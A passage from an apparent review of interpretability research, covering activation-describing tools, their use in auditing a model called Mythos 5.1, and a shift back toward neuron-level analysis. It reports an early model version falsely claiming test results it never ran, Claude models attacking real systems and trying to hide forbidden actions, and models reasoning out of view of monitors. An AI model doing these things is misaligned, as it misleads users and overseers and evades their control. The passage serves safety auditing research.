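Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The description needs no separate labels, unlike a sparse autoencoder's feature strengths. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the test of sparse probes on 113 datasets, is one of the method's lead developers.

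For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the tool to a Claude-based investigator, which looked for places where the model's activations seemed to differ from what it wrote. In one coding session, an early version of the model claimed that its second strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, though it could not run code. The descriptions of its activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". People reviewed the patterns the investigator found, and Anthropic concluded that none indicated a significant alignment problem.

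Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the new method's training directly rewards faithful descriptions. A description could therefore be convincing but wrong, so they checked their case studies with other methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can invent the thoughts it is meant to reveal, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that AI agents equipped with the tool beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

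Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team used to focus on fully explaining models by breaking them into understandable components. In the year before the update, it moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

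Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has helped investigate these incidents. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. The decision resembles DeepMind's change of direction, but these reasons are about what models now do, so they are weak evidence that failed tests of sparse autoencoders drove it.

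### A return to neurons

Some researchers have a different reason for giving up sparse autoencoders. They think the method may be unnecessary. The case for it rests on the idea that a network represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons when it has too few to give each concept its own. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for this idea. Almost no neurons had seemed interpretable in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are interpretable after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same model size and training data.

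Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and argues that it holds for language models too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons in MLP layers are sparse, can be described briefly, and respond predictably. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is a companion paper from Cammarata's company, Goodfire. It includes random directions as a baseline, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for BERT.
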